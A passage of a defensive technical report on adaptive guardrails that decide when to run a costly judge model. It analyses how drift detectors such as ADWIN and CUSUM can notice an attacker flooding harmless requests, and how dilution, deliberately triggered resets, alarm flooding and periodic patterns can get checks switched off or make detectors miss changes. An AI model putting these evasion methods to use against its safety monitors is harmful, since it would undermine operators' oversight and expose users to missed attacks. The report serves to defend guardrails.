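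An operator can often avoid the choice by limiting how many judge calls each account can make. If the 10,000 ordinary requests come from 10,000 accounts and the attacker has 100 accounts, a limit of ten calls per account per hour gives the attacker at most 1,000 calls an hour and leaves plenty for everyone else. Requests above the limit should wait or fail, because if they passed unchecked, an attacker could use up the allowance and then send the real attack. The operator can also reserve some capacity for random checks, so that the learner still gets information about attacks during a flood. Requests that the judge had no time to read should be logged as unchecked, because logging them as harmless would make the flood look like evidence that the judge isn't needed.

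## How ADWIN detects a change, and which changes it misses

A long run of harmless requests leaves traces in a guardrail's records, so an operator could monitor those records and respond when they change. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a popular algorithm for detecting such changes. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* to replace fixed-size windows, which require guessing in advance how quickly the data will change. ADWIN lengthens its window while the data look stable and shortens it when they appear to change.

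### One step of the algorithm

ADWIN reads a single stream of numbers. In the running example, this could be a 1 for each judge call that catches an attack and a 0 for each call that doesn't. For every new number, ADWIN does the following:

1. It adds the number to the window.
2. It tries each way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit, it drops the older part and tests what remains in the same way.
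4. If no split exceeds the limit, it keeps everything and waits for the next number.

For values between 0 and 1, the limit is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4n/\delta)}{2m}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}.$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of values in the older and newer parts, $n$ is their total, and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm at each step. Because $m$ is always smaller than both $n_0$ and $n_1$, a few recent values can trigger an alarm only if they differ greatly from the rest. The $n$ inside the logarithm raises the limit slightly to allow for the many splits ADWIN tries.

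With two halves of 1,000 values and $\delta = 0.002$, $m$ is 500 and the limit is about 0.12. ADWIN would therefore detect a drop in the average from 50% to 35%, but not from 50% to 40%.

This limit allows for the noisiest possible data, which makes it needlessly high for a signal that is almost always 0. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a more sensitive version for practical use, which takes account of the variance $\sigma^2$ of the values in the window:

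$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2n/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{3m}.$$

The second term matters mainly when one part of the window is small. If only about 2 in 1,000 values are 1s, this limit for the same two halves falls to 0.03, a quarter of the original.

Storing every value and testing every split would be slow for a long window. The efficient version, ADWIN2, groups values into buckets and stores only a summary of each. Older buckets are larger, with sizes that double. With up to five buckets of each size, about 90 buckets can summarise a million values. ADWIN2 tests splits only at the boundaries between buckets, so it can locate an old change only roughly.

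### What the guarantees cover

Bifet and Gavaldà give two guarantees for the original limit. If the true average has stayed the same throughout the window, ADWIN cuts the window at any given step with probability at most $\delta$. If the true averages on the two sides of some split differ by more than twice the limit, ADWIN drops the older side with probability at least $1-\delta$. A difference in the true averages of between one and two times the limit may or may not trigger an alarm.

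The guarantee against false alarms applies to each step separately. With $\delta = 0.002$, it allows up to 2,000 false alarms in a million steps, although the limit is loose enough that the real number should be far lower. Both guarantees also assume that the values are independent, and an attacker who adapts their requests to earlier responses can violate that assumption.

Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a gap in the original proof, which treats the window length as fixed even though it depends on the data. They use a slightly different limit and set $\delta$ to $1/T^3$ for a stream of $T$ values, so the probability of any false alarm in the whole stream is at most $2/T$. They also show that if the true average changes abruptly $M$ times, the error per step in ADWIN's average is at most of order $\sqrt{M/T}$,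 ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the size of the changes.

That result is strong for ordinary data but is not very informative about rare events. For four changes in a million steps, $\sqrt{M/T}$ is 0.002. In the running example, enough dilution to make the judge worthless lowers its catches from 0.3% of calls to 0.1%, also a change of 0.002.

### How long ADWIN takes to notice missing catches

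With the original limit and a window split into equal halves, ADWIN would need about 12 million judge calls to detect a fall from 0.3% to 0.1%. The variance-based limit reduces this to about 120,000, half of them after the change. If the window already holds a million calls from before the change, about 46,000 new ones are enough. The attacker in this example sends two harmless requests for every ordinary one, so about 31,000 of those 46,000 calls would be for the attacker's requests.

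Sending nothing but harmless requests makes the change larger, because the catch rate falls to zero. With a million earlier calls in the window, ADWIN then raises an alarm after about 22,500 requests. Whether this is soon enough depends on how quickly the learner forgets:

- A learner that averages its whole record of a million calls drops the judge after two million harmless requests. ADWIN would warn the operator long before that.
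- A learner with a decay of 0.001 per request drops the judge after about 1,100 harmless requests in a row, so ADWIN's warning would come about 20 times too late.

A learner that never forgets is also at risk if its record is short. With a plain average, ADWIN detects the change in time only if the record holds more than about 15,000 calls. Rare catches are therefore a weak signal for the guardrails that most need a warning. The reward-consistency test that Wang and colleagues proposed for bandits has the same weakness.

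CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older method that can be quicker if the operator knows what change to look for. It adds up evidence for that change, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If it is set to detect a fall in the catch rate from 0.3% to 0.1%, each call without a catch raises the total slightly, and each catch cancels about 550 such calls. With a threshold that guarantees an average of at least a million calls between false alarms, the alarm would come about 15,000 calls after the change. ADWIN doesn't need a target rate, which is its main advantage when the operator can't predict the change. The Page–Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes it as comparing current accuracy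 with the average over older data, so it doesn't need a fixed target either, but gradual poisoning can shift that average.

### Choosing what to monitor

ADWIN needs a number for each request, but that number doesn't have to record whether the guardrail caught something. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) points out that many drift detectors monitor a model's error rate, which requires costly true labels, whereas ADWIN can monitor any real-valued signal. A guardrail's operator could use several signals that don't require labelling live traffic.

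Monitoring the judge's reward adds nothing to monitoring its catches, because the two rise and fall together. The table compares other signals using the variance-based limit and $\delta = 0.002$. The window starts with 1,000 values for planted tests and a million for the other signals.

| Signal | Change during the attack | Values needed after the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches per judge call | 0.3% to 0.1% | 46,000 | No new values once the judge is off |
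| Share of requests the judge reads | 100% to 0% | 14 | The alarm comes after the learner has dropped the judge |
| Share of requests on one topic | 5% to 68% | 35 | An attacker can copy the usual mix of topics |
| Planted attacks that only the judge can catch | 75% caught to 0% | 30 | Says little about attacks unlike the planted ones |

The checking rate is very easy to monitor, and a greedy learner that stops using the judge would set off an alarm almost immediately. But a learner that is supposed to save money by skipping the judge will also change its checking rate for good reasons, so operators should expect many alarms that need no action. The signal is most useful for actions that should nearly always be checked, such as deleting files.

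Monitoring the mix of request topics can expose an attack before it succeeds. The figures in the table assume that the attacker sends twice as many requests as everyone else combined, all on a topic that normally makes up 5% of traffic. If the attacker instead spreads harmless requests across topics in their usual proportions, the mix doesn't change. This is enough to dilute a single average, but it is an inefficient way to influence a contextual learner's estimate for one topic.

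Planted tests are attacks that the operator sends through the live guardrail to see whether it stops them. They measure detection directly, and they still provide information after the learner has stopped using the judge. They resemble the canaries that Shire and Kim used to check a guardrail after a model update. They also resemble the functional tests in HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors that Xin and colleagues cite in their work on toxicity moderation.

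If one request in 1,000 is a test, ADWIN would take about 30,000 requests to collect thirty tests and raise an alarm after the learner dropped the judge. One test per 100 requests would shorten this to 3,000. For planted tests, a simpler rule works better than ADWIN, because the operator knows what the result should be. If the judge normally catches 75% of planted tests, the probability of five misses in a row is about 0.1%, so that many consecutive misses are good reason to investigate.

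The tests have to follow the same path as real requests, because a guardrail that recognised them and always sent them to the judge would pass every time. A contextual learner needs tests in each group of requests that it could learn to check less often. The operator also has to keep the test results out of the learner's reward. Otherwise each planted attack that the judge caught would add 9.99 units to the learner's record, and the learner would overestimate how common attacks are.

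### How a slow change moves the baseline

Suppose the catch rate stays at 0.3% for a million judge calls, then falls steadily to 0.1% over the next million. ADWIN raises its first alarm about 550,000 calls into the decline, when the rate has already fallen to 0.19%. A sudden fall of the same size would have triggered an alarm after 46,000 calls.

ADWIN eventually detects a slow decline because it keeps old values for comparison until it raises an alarm. A detector that compares only two short recent windows is more likely to miss one. But ADWIN then drops the older part of the window and keeps mostly values from the decline, so it compares later values with a baseline that has already fallen. A long decline can produce several alarms, each for a modest change, and an operator who treats them as routine may never notice how far the rate has fallen in total.

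Komiyama and colleagues also analysed gradual change. If the true average moves by at most $b$ per step, the window typically grows to the order of $b^{-2/3}$ values, and ADWIN's error is of order $b^{1/3}$. In the example above, $b$ is $2\times10^{-9}$ and $b^{1/3}$ is about 0.0013, close to the fall of 0.0011 before the first alarm. A slower change therefore leaves a smaller error. This suits an operator who wants an up-to-date estimate, but it doesn't help one looking for attacks, because ADWIN's estimate can follow a poisoned stream accurately throughout its decline.

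As with learned thresholds, the remedy is to also compare recent traffic with a fixed reference, such as a CUSUM target the operator chooses or a frozen sample from a trusted period.

### What an overall average conceals

A change confined to one group of requests is hard to detect in the average over all requests. Suppose a guardrail blocks 5% of all requests, and one sensitive topic makes up 1% of traffic and has 30% of its requests blocked. If the guardrail stops blocking anything on that topic, the overall blocking rate falls only to 4.7%. Comparing two equal halves of its window, ADWIN needs about 440,000 requests after the change to detect this. If it monitors the topic separately, it needs only about 165 requests on that topic, or about 16,500 requests overall.

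Xin and colleagues tested this idea in DriftGuard, their system for moderating toxic comments. It compares each new batch of comments with a fixed reference batch, using five kinds of monitor:

- **Global drift** measures how much the general wording has changed, by comparing the frequencies of short sequences of characters.
- **Identity harm** measures the change in attacks on people's identity.
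- **Uncertainty** measures whether the classifier has become less sure of its verdicts.
- **Toxic risk** measures whether the classifier now predicts more toxicity.
- **False-negative risk** measures whether the share of comments that are toxic but missed has risen.

Two of these use two measurements each, so the system has seven thresholds, and crossing any one triggers an update. In one experiment, the classifier learned from older comments in Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, and moderated later ones. In the other, it learned from one dataset and moderated DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to be difficult for classifiers.

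| Monitor | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global drift | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rate of identity attacks | 0.005 | **0.033** | not available |
| Uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Average predicted toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
| False-negative risk | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

The bold figures exceeded their thresholds. The global monitor raised no alarm in either case, although the classifier was missing more toxic comments in both. This supports monitoring particular harms, but a global threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.30 would have detected the second change. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as operating choices, and they don't report how often the seven monitors would raise an alarm on unchanged traffic. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm per batch could approach 7%.

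On Civil Comments, the only monitors that detected the change relied on labels, which the dataset already included. Monitors that used only the text or the classifier's output detected nothing. This is a problem for live guardrails, which may not have labels immediately. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models in that case, but they tested only offline. On DynaHate, where the change was much larger, the classifier's output was enough to detect it.

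After an alarm, DriftGuard updated the classifier on 800 examples, prioritizing likely misses, likely false positives and uncertain cases. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Updating on a random but balanced selection instead raised these shares to 85.0% and 81.7%. The paper also reports that random selection left a smaller share of all comments toxic and undetected, but this doesn't fit the other figures. About half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic, so catching 85.0% of the toxic comments would leave about 7.5% of all comments toxic and undetected, not the reported 5.0%.

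DriftGuard doesn't use ADWIN, and these experiments didn't test it against an attacker. Its fixed reference should make it hard to poison the baseline gradually. But its updates use recent traffic, and prioritising harmless comments that the classifier scores as toxic could help an attacker who sends borderline requests.

### Deliberate attacks on drift detectors

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that some detectors that compare two windows of data can miss a real change completely, even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference. A detector that compares two adjacent day-long windows cannot detect a pattern that repeats every day, because both windows always contain the same mixture. A detector that compares a sliding window of recent data with a fixed reference, as Leong's monitor for safety classifiers does, misses patterns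 that repeat with the length of the sliding window and have the same average as the reference.

Experiments on synthetic streams of 1,000 samples agreed with the theory in nearly every case. For one repeating pattern, neither a detector with two sliding windows of 100 samples nor one with a fixed reference of 100 samples found a significant change. Lengthening the fixed reference to 150 samples made the change detectable. Combining detectors with different windows reduces the number of patterns that go undetected, because every detector in the set has to miss a pattern for it to go undetected.

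An attacker would need to know the window length to exploit this, and the first repetition would normally be visible because the earlier traffic didn't contain the pattern. The blind spot can also be useful. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, they mostly detected weekends with one-day windows, but mainly found the leak with one-week windows, which hid the weekly rhythm. A guardrail operator might choose a one-week window for the same reason, which would make an attack with a weekly rhythm harder to see.

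Hinder and colleagues didn't test ADWIN, but their theorem suggests that it doesn't have this blind spot. ADWIN tries every split of a growing window, and the two sides are equal at every split only if the average is constant. With finite data it can still miss a burst that is too short to exceed the limit, such as the 1,100 harmless requests that defeat the forgetful learner. It also can't detect a change that leaves the average of the signal it monitors the same. If an attacker made the guardrail check fewer risky requests and more ordinary ones, the overall checking rate might not change.

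Korycki and Krawczyk describe two ways an attacker can do harm by poisoning the data stream. False data sent during a stable period can make the system adapt to a change that never happened, and false data sent during a real change can slow or block the adaptation it needs. They tested five established detectors, not including ADWIN, on 12 data streams. When they gave 5% or 10% of the examples wrong labels, the classifiers that relied on the detectors lost some accuracy but still worked acceptably. At higher rates, up to 25%, all five detectors increasingly failed to trigger updates at the right times, and in many cases accuracy approached chance.

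Someone who sends only harmless requests can't assign wrong labels. Korycki and Krawczyk's other type of attack is closer to this case, because it inserts clusters of 250 similar examples that look like a coherent new kind of data. A hundred clusters make up only 2.5% of a stream of a million examples. They proposed a detector that learns to reduce the influence of suspicious examples, and it still performed well with 25% wrong labels. However, they expect an attacker to supply only a small part of the data, and consider it highly unlikely that attackers would supply as much as legitimate sources. In the running example, dilution requires the attacker to send two thirds of the traffic, so a detector built on that expectation could wrongly treat the attacker's requests as the new normal.

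More poisoning doesn't always help the attacker. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes attacks on a malware classifier paired with a detector that picks out unusual files. Human analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files, so a malicious file succeeded only if the classifier passed it and it wasn't among those 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could add harmless, correctly labelled files containing a hidden pattern, then put the same pattern in malware.

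Adding more of these poisoned files could lower the attack's success rate against CADE, one of the two detectors. CADE compresses each file into a short description from which it tries to reconstruct the original. To tell the many poisoned files apart, it had to spread out their descriptions, which moved them away from those of ordinary harmless files and made malware with the same pattern look more unusual. Even without poisoning, large enough alterations to a malicious file made it more conspicuous to CADE. Yang, Lie and Papernot found that the other detector, Transcendent, sometimes responded differently to large alterations, so this protection depends on the detector's design. Both detectors test individual files, whereas ADWIN monitors an average, and a single harmless request with no hidden pattern gives neither kind much to detect.

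*Online AutoML* (2026) tested ADWIN on poisoned data from networks of connected devices. When the attacker flipped labels or added noise, ADWIN was less sensitive than EDDM, a detector that tracks the distance between a classifier's successive errors. EDDM's alarms varied considerably with the classifier and the type of attack. More alarms aren't necessarily better, because attackers can easily trigger a detector that responds to every disturbance.

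### Working out what caused an alarm

An alarm shows that a signal has changed, but not why. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) criticises drift detection for treating every change alike, which makes it ineffective when the change is an attacker's response to the deployed system. In the running example, a fall in catches from 0.3% to 0.1% could mean that someone is diluting the traffic, attackers have gone elsewhere, or they have found a method the judge misses. Skipping the judge might be sensible if attackers have gone elsewhere, but it would be a bad mistake in the other two cases.

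Counting catches per hour as well as per call helps separate these cases while the judge still runs on every request. Dilution leaves catches per hour about the same but triples the number of judge calls. If attackers leave or switch to a method the judge can't detect, catches per hour fall and the number of calls hardly changes. User reports can then help distinguish a lull from a new method, as can planted tests that include attacks of the new kind.

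A successful product launch is harder to distinguish from dilution, because it also brings many harmless requests and leaves catches per hour unchanged. Checking which accounts send the new requests helps only if the attacker has few accounts. The remaining difference is that new customers usually stay, while an attacker stops sending harmless requests once they are no longer needed.

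## What a reset should restore, and how resets can be abused

A guardrail has to respond to an alarm before anyone knows what caused it. Many adaptive systems respond with a reset, which discards or replaces what the learner has learned. A reset works well when users' behaviour has changed permanently, but after a dilution attack it can delete the evidence that the judge was worth running.

### How an ADWIN alarm resets a bandit

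Komiyama and colleagues combined ADWIN with a bandit to make the adaptive resetting bandit (ADR). The learner follows an ordinary rule such as UCB or Thompson sampling, while a separate detector for each option monitors its rewards. If any detector finds a change, ADR deletes the records of every option and restarts the rule.

When plain ADWIN detects a change, it keeps the newer part of the window. ADR deletes the whole window, because the newer part may still contain rewards from before the change, and a learner tries poor options too rarely to correct its estimates of them quickly. In simulations, a variant that kept the newer part did about as well, so the choice seems to matter little under ordinary drift.

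If rewards never change, ADR's regret is of order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. With $K$ options and $M$ abrupt changes, it is at most of order $\sqrt{MKT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the average rewards drift by at most $T^{-d}$ per round, the bound is $\sqrt{K}\,T^{1-d/3}$. Most bandits designed for changing rewards reach similar bounds by trying every option at random from time to time. This adds regret even when nothing changes, which ADR avoids.

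These bounds are too loose to protect the judge in the running example. With two options and four abrupt changes in a million requests, $\sqrt{MKT}$ is about 2,800, or 28,000 units when rewards span 10 units. Running the judge on a million ordinary requests is worth only 20,000 units.

The bounds for changing rewards also assume that changes are global, meaning that when one option's average reward moves, all the others move roughly in proportion. The learner can then detect any change by watching the option it already prefers. This assumption is reasonable for one of the paper's datasets, which comes from sensors in a single power plant, but it is false for a guardrail, because skipping the judge earns 0 however the traffic changes. Once the learner has dropped the judge, every reward it receives is 0, so no detector watching those rewards can find a change.

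Komiyama and colleagues also tested a case that breaks the assumption, with only 10 of 100 options changing. ADR with Thompson sampling sometimes missed the changes, and its regret then grew in proportion to the number of rounds. It still beat the methods that explore at random, but random exploration adds much more regret with 100 options than with two.

*Adaptive Requesting in Decentralized Edge Networks via Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhuang, Yang and Chen, 2026) applies the idea to devices that choose between network access nodes to get the freshest data. When ADWIN detects a change, a device deletes all the relevant statistics. The method allows abrupt and gradual changes to occur together, but the bound for abrupt changes still assumes they are global, and the evidence comes from simulations. The method also sets aside some rounds to monitor the option the device has chosen most often.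 In a guardrail that had long since stopped using the judge, that option would be skipping the judge.

### How a reset can erase the honest history

Suppose the judge has checked a million ordinary requests, with 3,000 catches and an average reward of 0.02. An attacker then sends only harmless requests, and ADWIN raises an alarm after about 22,500 of them. The judge's average over the whole record is still 0.0193 at that point. Without a detector, a learner using that average would keep the judge until the attacker had sent two million requests.

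ADWIN now drops the older part of the window. The remaining record is about 22,500 judge calls with no catches, so the average becomes −0.01 and the learner stops using the judge. At the earlier hypothetical price of $0.001 per request, the automatic response to the alarm has cut the cost of the attack by almost 99%, from $2,000 to about $22. If the software instead dropped old data gradually, the learner would keep using the judge until about 31,000 harmless requests, which is hardly better.

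The attacker doesn't need to be the only sender. If the attacker sends four harmless requests for every ordinary one, ADWIN raises an alarm after about 32,500 judge calls, 26,000 of them for the attacker's requests. The newer part again has a negative average. Against the full record, the attacker would need four million harmless requests at the same ratio.

Exploration doesn't help the learner recover here. A learner would normally run the judge less often as the judge's record worsened, but in this case the judge runs on all 22,500 requests while the old record still looks good, and the reset then leaves only the bad part of the record. A UCB learner with an exploration weight of 0.1 would not try the judge again within any realistic time, and a Thompson learner would try it on about one request in six billion.

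Classifiers that retrain after an alarm have a similar weakness. Korycki and Krawczyk describe the usual arrangement, in which the system starts saving recent examples when a detector gives a warning. If the detector confirms the change, a new classifier trained on those examples replaces the old one. When an attacker's traffic caused the warning, most of the saved examples come from the attacker.

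Looking only for changes in malicious traffic would also miss dilution. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* defines adversarial drift as a change in malicious samples alone, aimed at the deployed classifier, but dilution changes the harmless traffic and leaves the attacks as they were. A guardrail that treated every change in harmless traffic as innocent would therefore relearn from the attacker's requests.

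### Four responses to an alarm

The operator can choose what the guardrail does after an alarm. It can discard everything it has learned, as ADR does, or keep only the recent window, as plain ADWIN does. It can return to a safe default, which is a stored configuration that no live traffic has influenced. Here, that default runs the judge on every request. Or it can run all checks until someone has labelled a trusted sample, then use that sample to determine what to do next.

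The table gives approximate losses in the running example over 10,000 requests, compared with the best choice for those requests. The learner is UCB with a weight of 0.1, and it was running the judge on every request before the alarm. In the false alarm case, another signal triggered the reset, and the recent window holds about 20,000 ordinary requests. In the genuine change case, prevalence has fallen permanently from 1% to 0.1%. In the attack case, the attacker sends another 5,000 harmless requests after the alarm and then stops, and the loss covers the next 10,000 ordinary requests.

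| Response | False alarm | Genuine change in use | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget everything | 15 units | 10 units | 160 units |
| Keep the recent window | almost none | almost none | 200 units |
| Return to the safe default | none | 70 units | none |
| Run all checks until a trusted sample is labelled | labelling only | 35 units plus labelling | labelling only |

Erasing everything the guardrail has learned does little harm unless the attacker continues after the reset. A new UCB learner runs the judge on roughly its first 650 requests. If those requests are ordinary traffic, there is an 86% chance that the judge catches a harmful one before the learner starts skipping checks. If the attacker sends them, the judge catches nothing, and by the end of the attacker's 5,000 harmless requests it runs on only about 2% of traffic.

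Keeping the recent window is the best response to a genuine change and the worst response to an attack. The safe default does worst after a genuine change, when it loses 70 units per 10,000 requests until someone loosens the guardrail. After three such periods, its total loss exceeds the loss from the attack in the table. A false alarm adds no loss only because the judge was already running. If a contextual learner had learned that it could safely skip the judge on 90% of requests, the safe default would waste up to 90 units per 10,000 requests.

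A trusted sample takes more work but ends the uncertainty. The table assumes the sample of 5,000 requests from established accounts described earlier, with a limit per account. Reviewers need to read only the requests that the judge alone flagged, because the decision depends only on the attacks that the judge alone catches. They would have to read more to find attacks that both checks miss. The limit per account still matters because a patient attacker could prepare established accounts in advance.

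A safe default can also become outdated when the model behind the guardrail changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* kept old thresholds in place through such changes. In 11 of its 18 main tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. An operator who restored an old threshold after a model change could therefore block many legitimate users or let more attacks through. The stored configuration needs testing after every model update, and both it and its reference data need protection from tampering.

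### Causing alarms on purpose

An attacker who can trigger resets has three ways to profit from them.

Frequent resets can stop the learner from gathering enough evidence. Suppose a guardrail keeps separate estimates for 100 equally common topics and attacks are spread evenly among them. If resets erase all its estimates every 20,000 requests, it receives only about 200 requests on each topic between resets, and 200 judge calls will more often than not catch no attacks.

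An attacker can also keep the operator's costs high by triggering alarms. In the earlier example of a sudden flood on one topic, ADWIN needed about 35 requests to detect the change, of which the attacker sent about 24. If every alarm makes a guardrail run the judge on the next 10,000 requests, when it would normally skip 90% of them, those 24 requests cause 9,000 extra judge calls. These calls cost the operator 90 units and might fill the judge's capacity.

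An attacker can also exploit the period just after a reset. A learner with a million recorded judge calls can process two million harmless requests without starting to skip the judge, but one whose records have just been erased starts to skip it after about 650. An attacker who triggers a reset through an unrelated signal, such as the mix of topics, can therefore carry out a dilution attack with far fewer requests.

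*Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in network security. In its design, an automated planner proposes actions such as limiting traffic or isolating a device, and a simple program called a governor accepts or rejects each proposal under fixed rules. One threat is policy oscillation, in which an attacker alternates between two kinds of behaviour to make the planner keep switching policies. After each switch, the active policy briefly fails to match the traffic, so frequent switches weaken protection even if no single decision is disastrous.

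The defence is a minimum interval between actions that affect the same part of the network. In the tests, this interval was half a second, and a program sent the governor 300 proposals at twice the permitted rate. The governor rejected 149 of them, almost exactly the expected half, since every second proposal arrived too early. The test therefore shows that the rule was working, but it provides little evidence about how well an attacker could adapt to it.

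The interval still left a transition during which traffic could get through. When Ahmad and colleagues timed bursts of traffic to follow an approved change, the exposed period averaged 2.6 milliseconds and about 1,300 bytes got through per burst. They rate this threat as only partly contained. The prototype had just one enforcement device and three endpoints. Its available actions include restoring the last approved stable state and asking a person for approval, but the test attacks triggered neither.

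Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a longer cooldown slows adaptation to harmless changes, and they leave the choice of length to future work. For a guardrail, the greater risk is that a long cooldown also delays necessary tightening. Suppose a service with 10,000 ordinary requests a day allows one change a day, and an attacker gets the judge switched off. During the next day, 30 more attacks pass, causing 300 units of harm.

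This problem comes from treating increases and decreases in checking alike. A guardrail could instead wait a long time before reducing checking and increase it immediately. An attacker could then keep the guardrail strict, but this would use at most 100 units of judge calls per 10,000 requests, as long as the judge had enough capacity. The wait before reducing checking would also have to be long enough to collect evidence. Half a second may suit a network controller, but a guardrail whose judge makes three useful catches in 1,000 requests would collect almost no evidence in that time.

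### A maintenance loop with an acceptance test

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built and tested a loop that doesn't automatically relearn from whatever traffic follows an alarm. It adds two small probes to an existing safety classifier, both of which read the classifier's internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other estimates the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. The estimates also provide a drift signal that needs no labels.

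After an alarm, the loop works as follows:

1. It records the mixture of traffic at the time of the alarm.
2. It obtains labels for 300 new examples in the same mixture and uses them to update the probes.
3. It tests the update on 300 other labelled examples. The share of unsafe items caught may be at most five percentage points below its level before the drift, and the share of safe items blocked at most five points above.
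4. If the update fails, the loop labels more examples and tries again, up to four attempts in all.
5. If every attempt fails, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself.

The main experiment used Meta's Llama Guard 3 and simulated drift by adding one of ten harm categories that the probes had not been trained on. Each category had ten runs, making 100 episodes. The loop passed its acceptance test in 79 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. When Sandoval and Topcu let it use all the suitable data they had, up to 3,720 labels, it passed in 87.

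The repairs improved detection less than these results suggest. The accepted update caught more unsafe items than the old probes in only 44 of the 79 repairs, and the median improvement was 1.4 percentage points. In many episodes the old probes must already have been close to the standard, so they needed little repair to pass the test. With 300 examples, the measured share of unsafe items caught had a standard error of three to seven points, which is large compared with the five-point tolerance.

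Sandoval and Topcu took the final step once, in an episode where more labels had not helped. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's own detection by about six points, but in four of five training runs the classifier then blocked too many safe items. With refitted probes, all five versions met the standard on a larger test set.

In a separate test, the monitor detected all ten categories in every run, typically when the new material reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler monitor, which compared the distributions of the classifier's scores, detected every category slightly later but raised no alarms in the runs without drift. Since each alarm requires at least 600 labels, the simpler monitor might be the better choice for an operator with few reviewers.

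Harmless requests could trigger the monitor too. In two further tests, Sandoval and Topcu added items that the classifier blocked but whose reference label was "safe". The monitor raised an alarm in all 20 runs, when the added items made up a median of 5.7% of traffic. Because their share rose steadily from zero, about 100 had been added by then. The alarms were justified, because the classifier was blocking too much. But an attacker who could write such requests might use about 100 of them to make the operator collect 600 labels.

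Sandoval and Topcu also show experimentally how a maintenance loop can gradually lose its honest baseline. After each accepted repair, their system adds the new harm category to its reference mixture at the rate that triggered the alarm. They ran five sequences of successive drifts. Two ended after three and four repairs, when a new category raised no alarm. In the longest sequence, more than half of the reference mixture had become attack material. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the system had no labels to show whether the new category was doing harm.

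The loop would also need to change to handle dilution, because an audit sampled from the mix of requests during an attack would consist mostly of the attacker's harmless requests. The operator should therefore also test each update on a fixed mix of requests from before the alarm. Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift without assuming an adversary and did not test a flood of typical harmless requests.

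### Loosening slowly and tightening fast

An operator could combine these ideas in the following procedure. The numbers suit the running example and would need adjusting for a real service.

1. When an alarm sounds, the guardrail saves the learner's record, stops updating it and runs every check on the affected kinds of request. Mandatory cheap checks continue as before.
2. The operator tests the safe default on stored harmless prompts and planted attacks, in case it has gone stale.
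3. Reviewers assess a sample of about 5,000 requests, with a limit per account. The operator compares the result with the saved record and gives the recent window no automatic priority.
4. If the sample supports less checking, the judge's rate falls from 100% to 50%, then 25%, then 10%. At least 10,000 requests must pass between steps, and each step must pass an acceptance test against the original standard.
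5. If a confirmed incident report or a run of missed planted attacks shows that detection has fallen, the judge immediately returns to 100%, with no cooldown.
6. If alarms keep recurring without a confirmed cause, the guardrail stays strict and a person decides whether to loosen it.

After a genuine fall in prevalence to 0.1%, running the judge on 100%, 50% and then 25% of requests, for 10,000 requests at each rate, would lose about 120 units more than switching it off at once. That is less than the 200 units lost in the first 10,000 ordinary requests after an attack if the recent window is kept. Scheduled planted tests should continue even without an alarm, because Hinder and colleagues found that drift detectors miss some changes.

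Researchers have tested some of these parts separately. Sandoval and Topcu tested the audit, the acceptance test and the escalation on simulated drift, and Ahmad and colleagues tested the minimum interval on a small network. Shire and Kim showed that clean stored prompts can restore a threshold's false-alarm rate. None of these studies tested the account-limited sample, the gradual reduction in checking or the rule that exempts tightening from the cooldown, and none tested the whole procedure against an attacker who sends only harmless requests.
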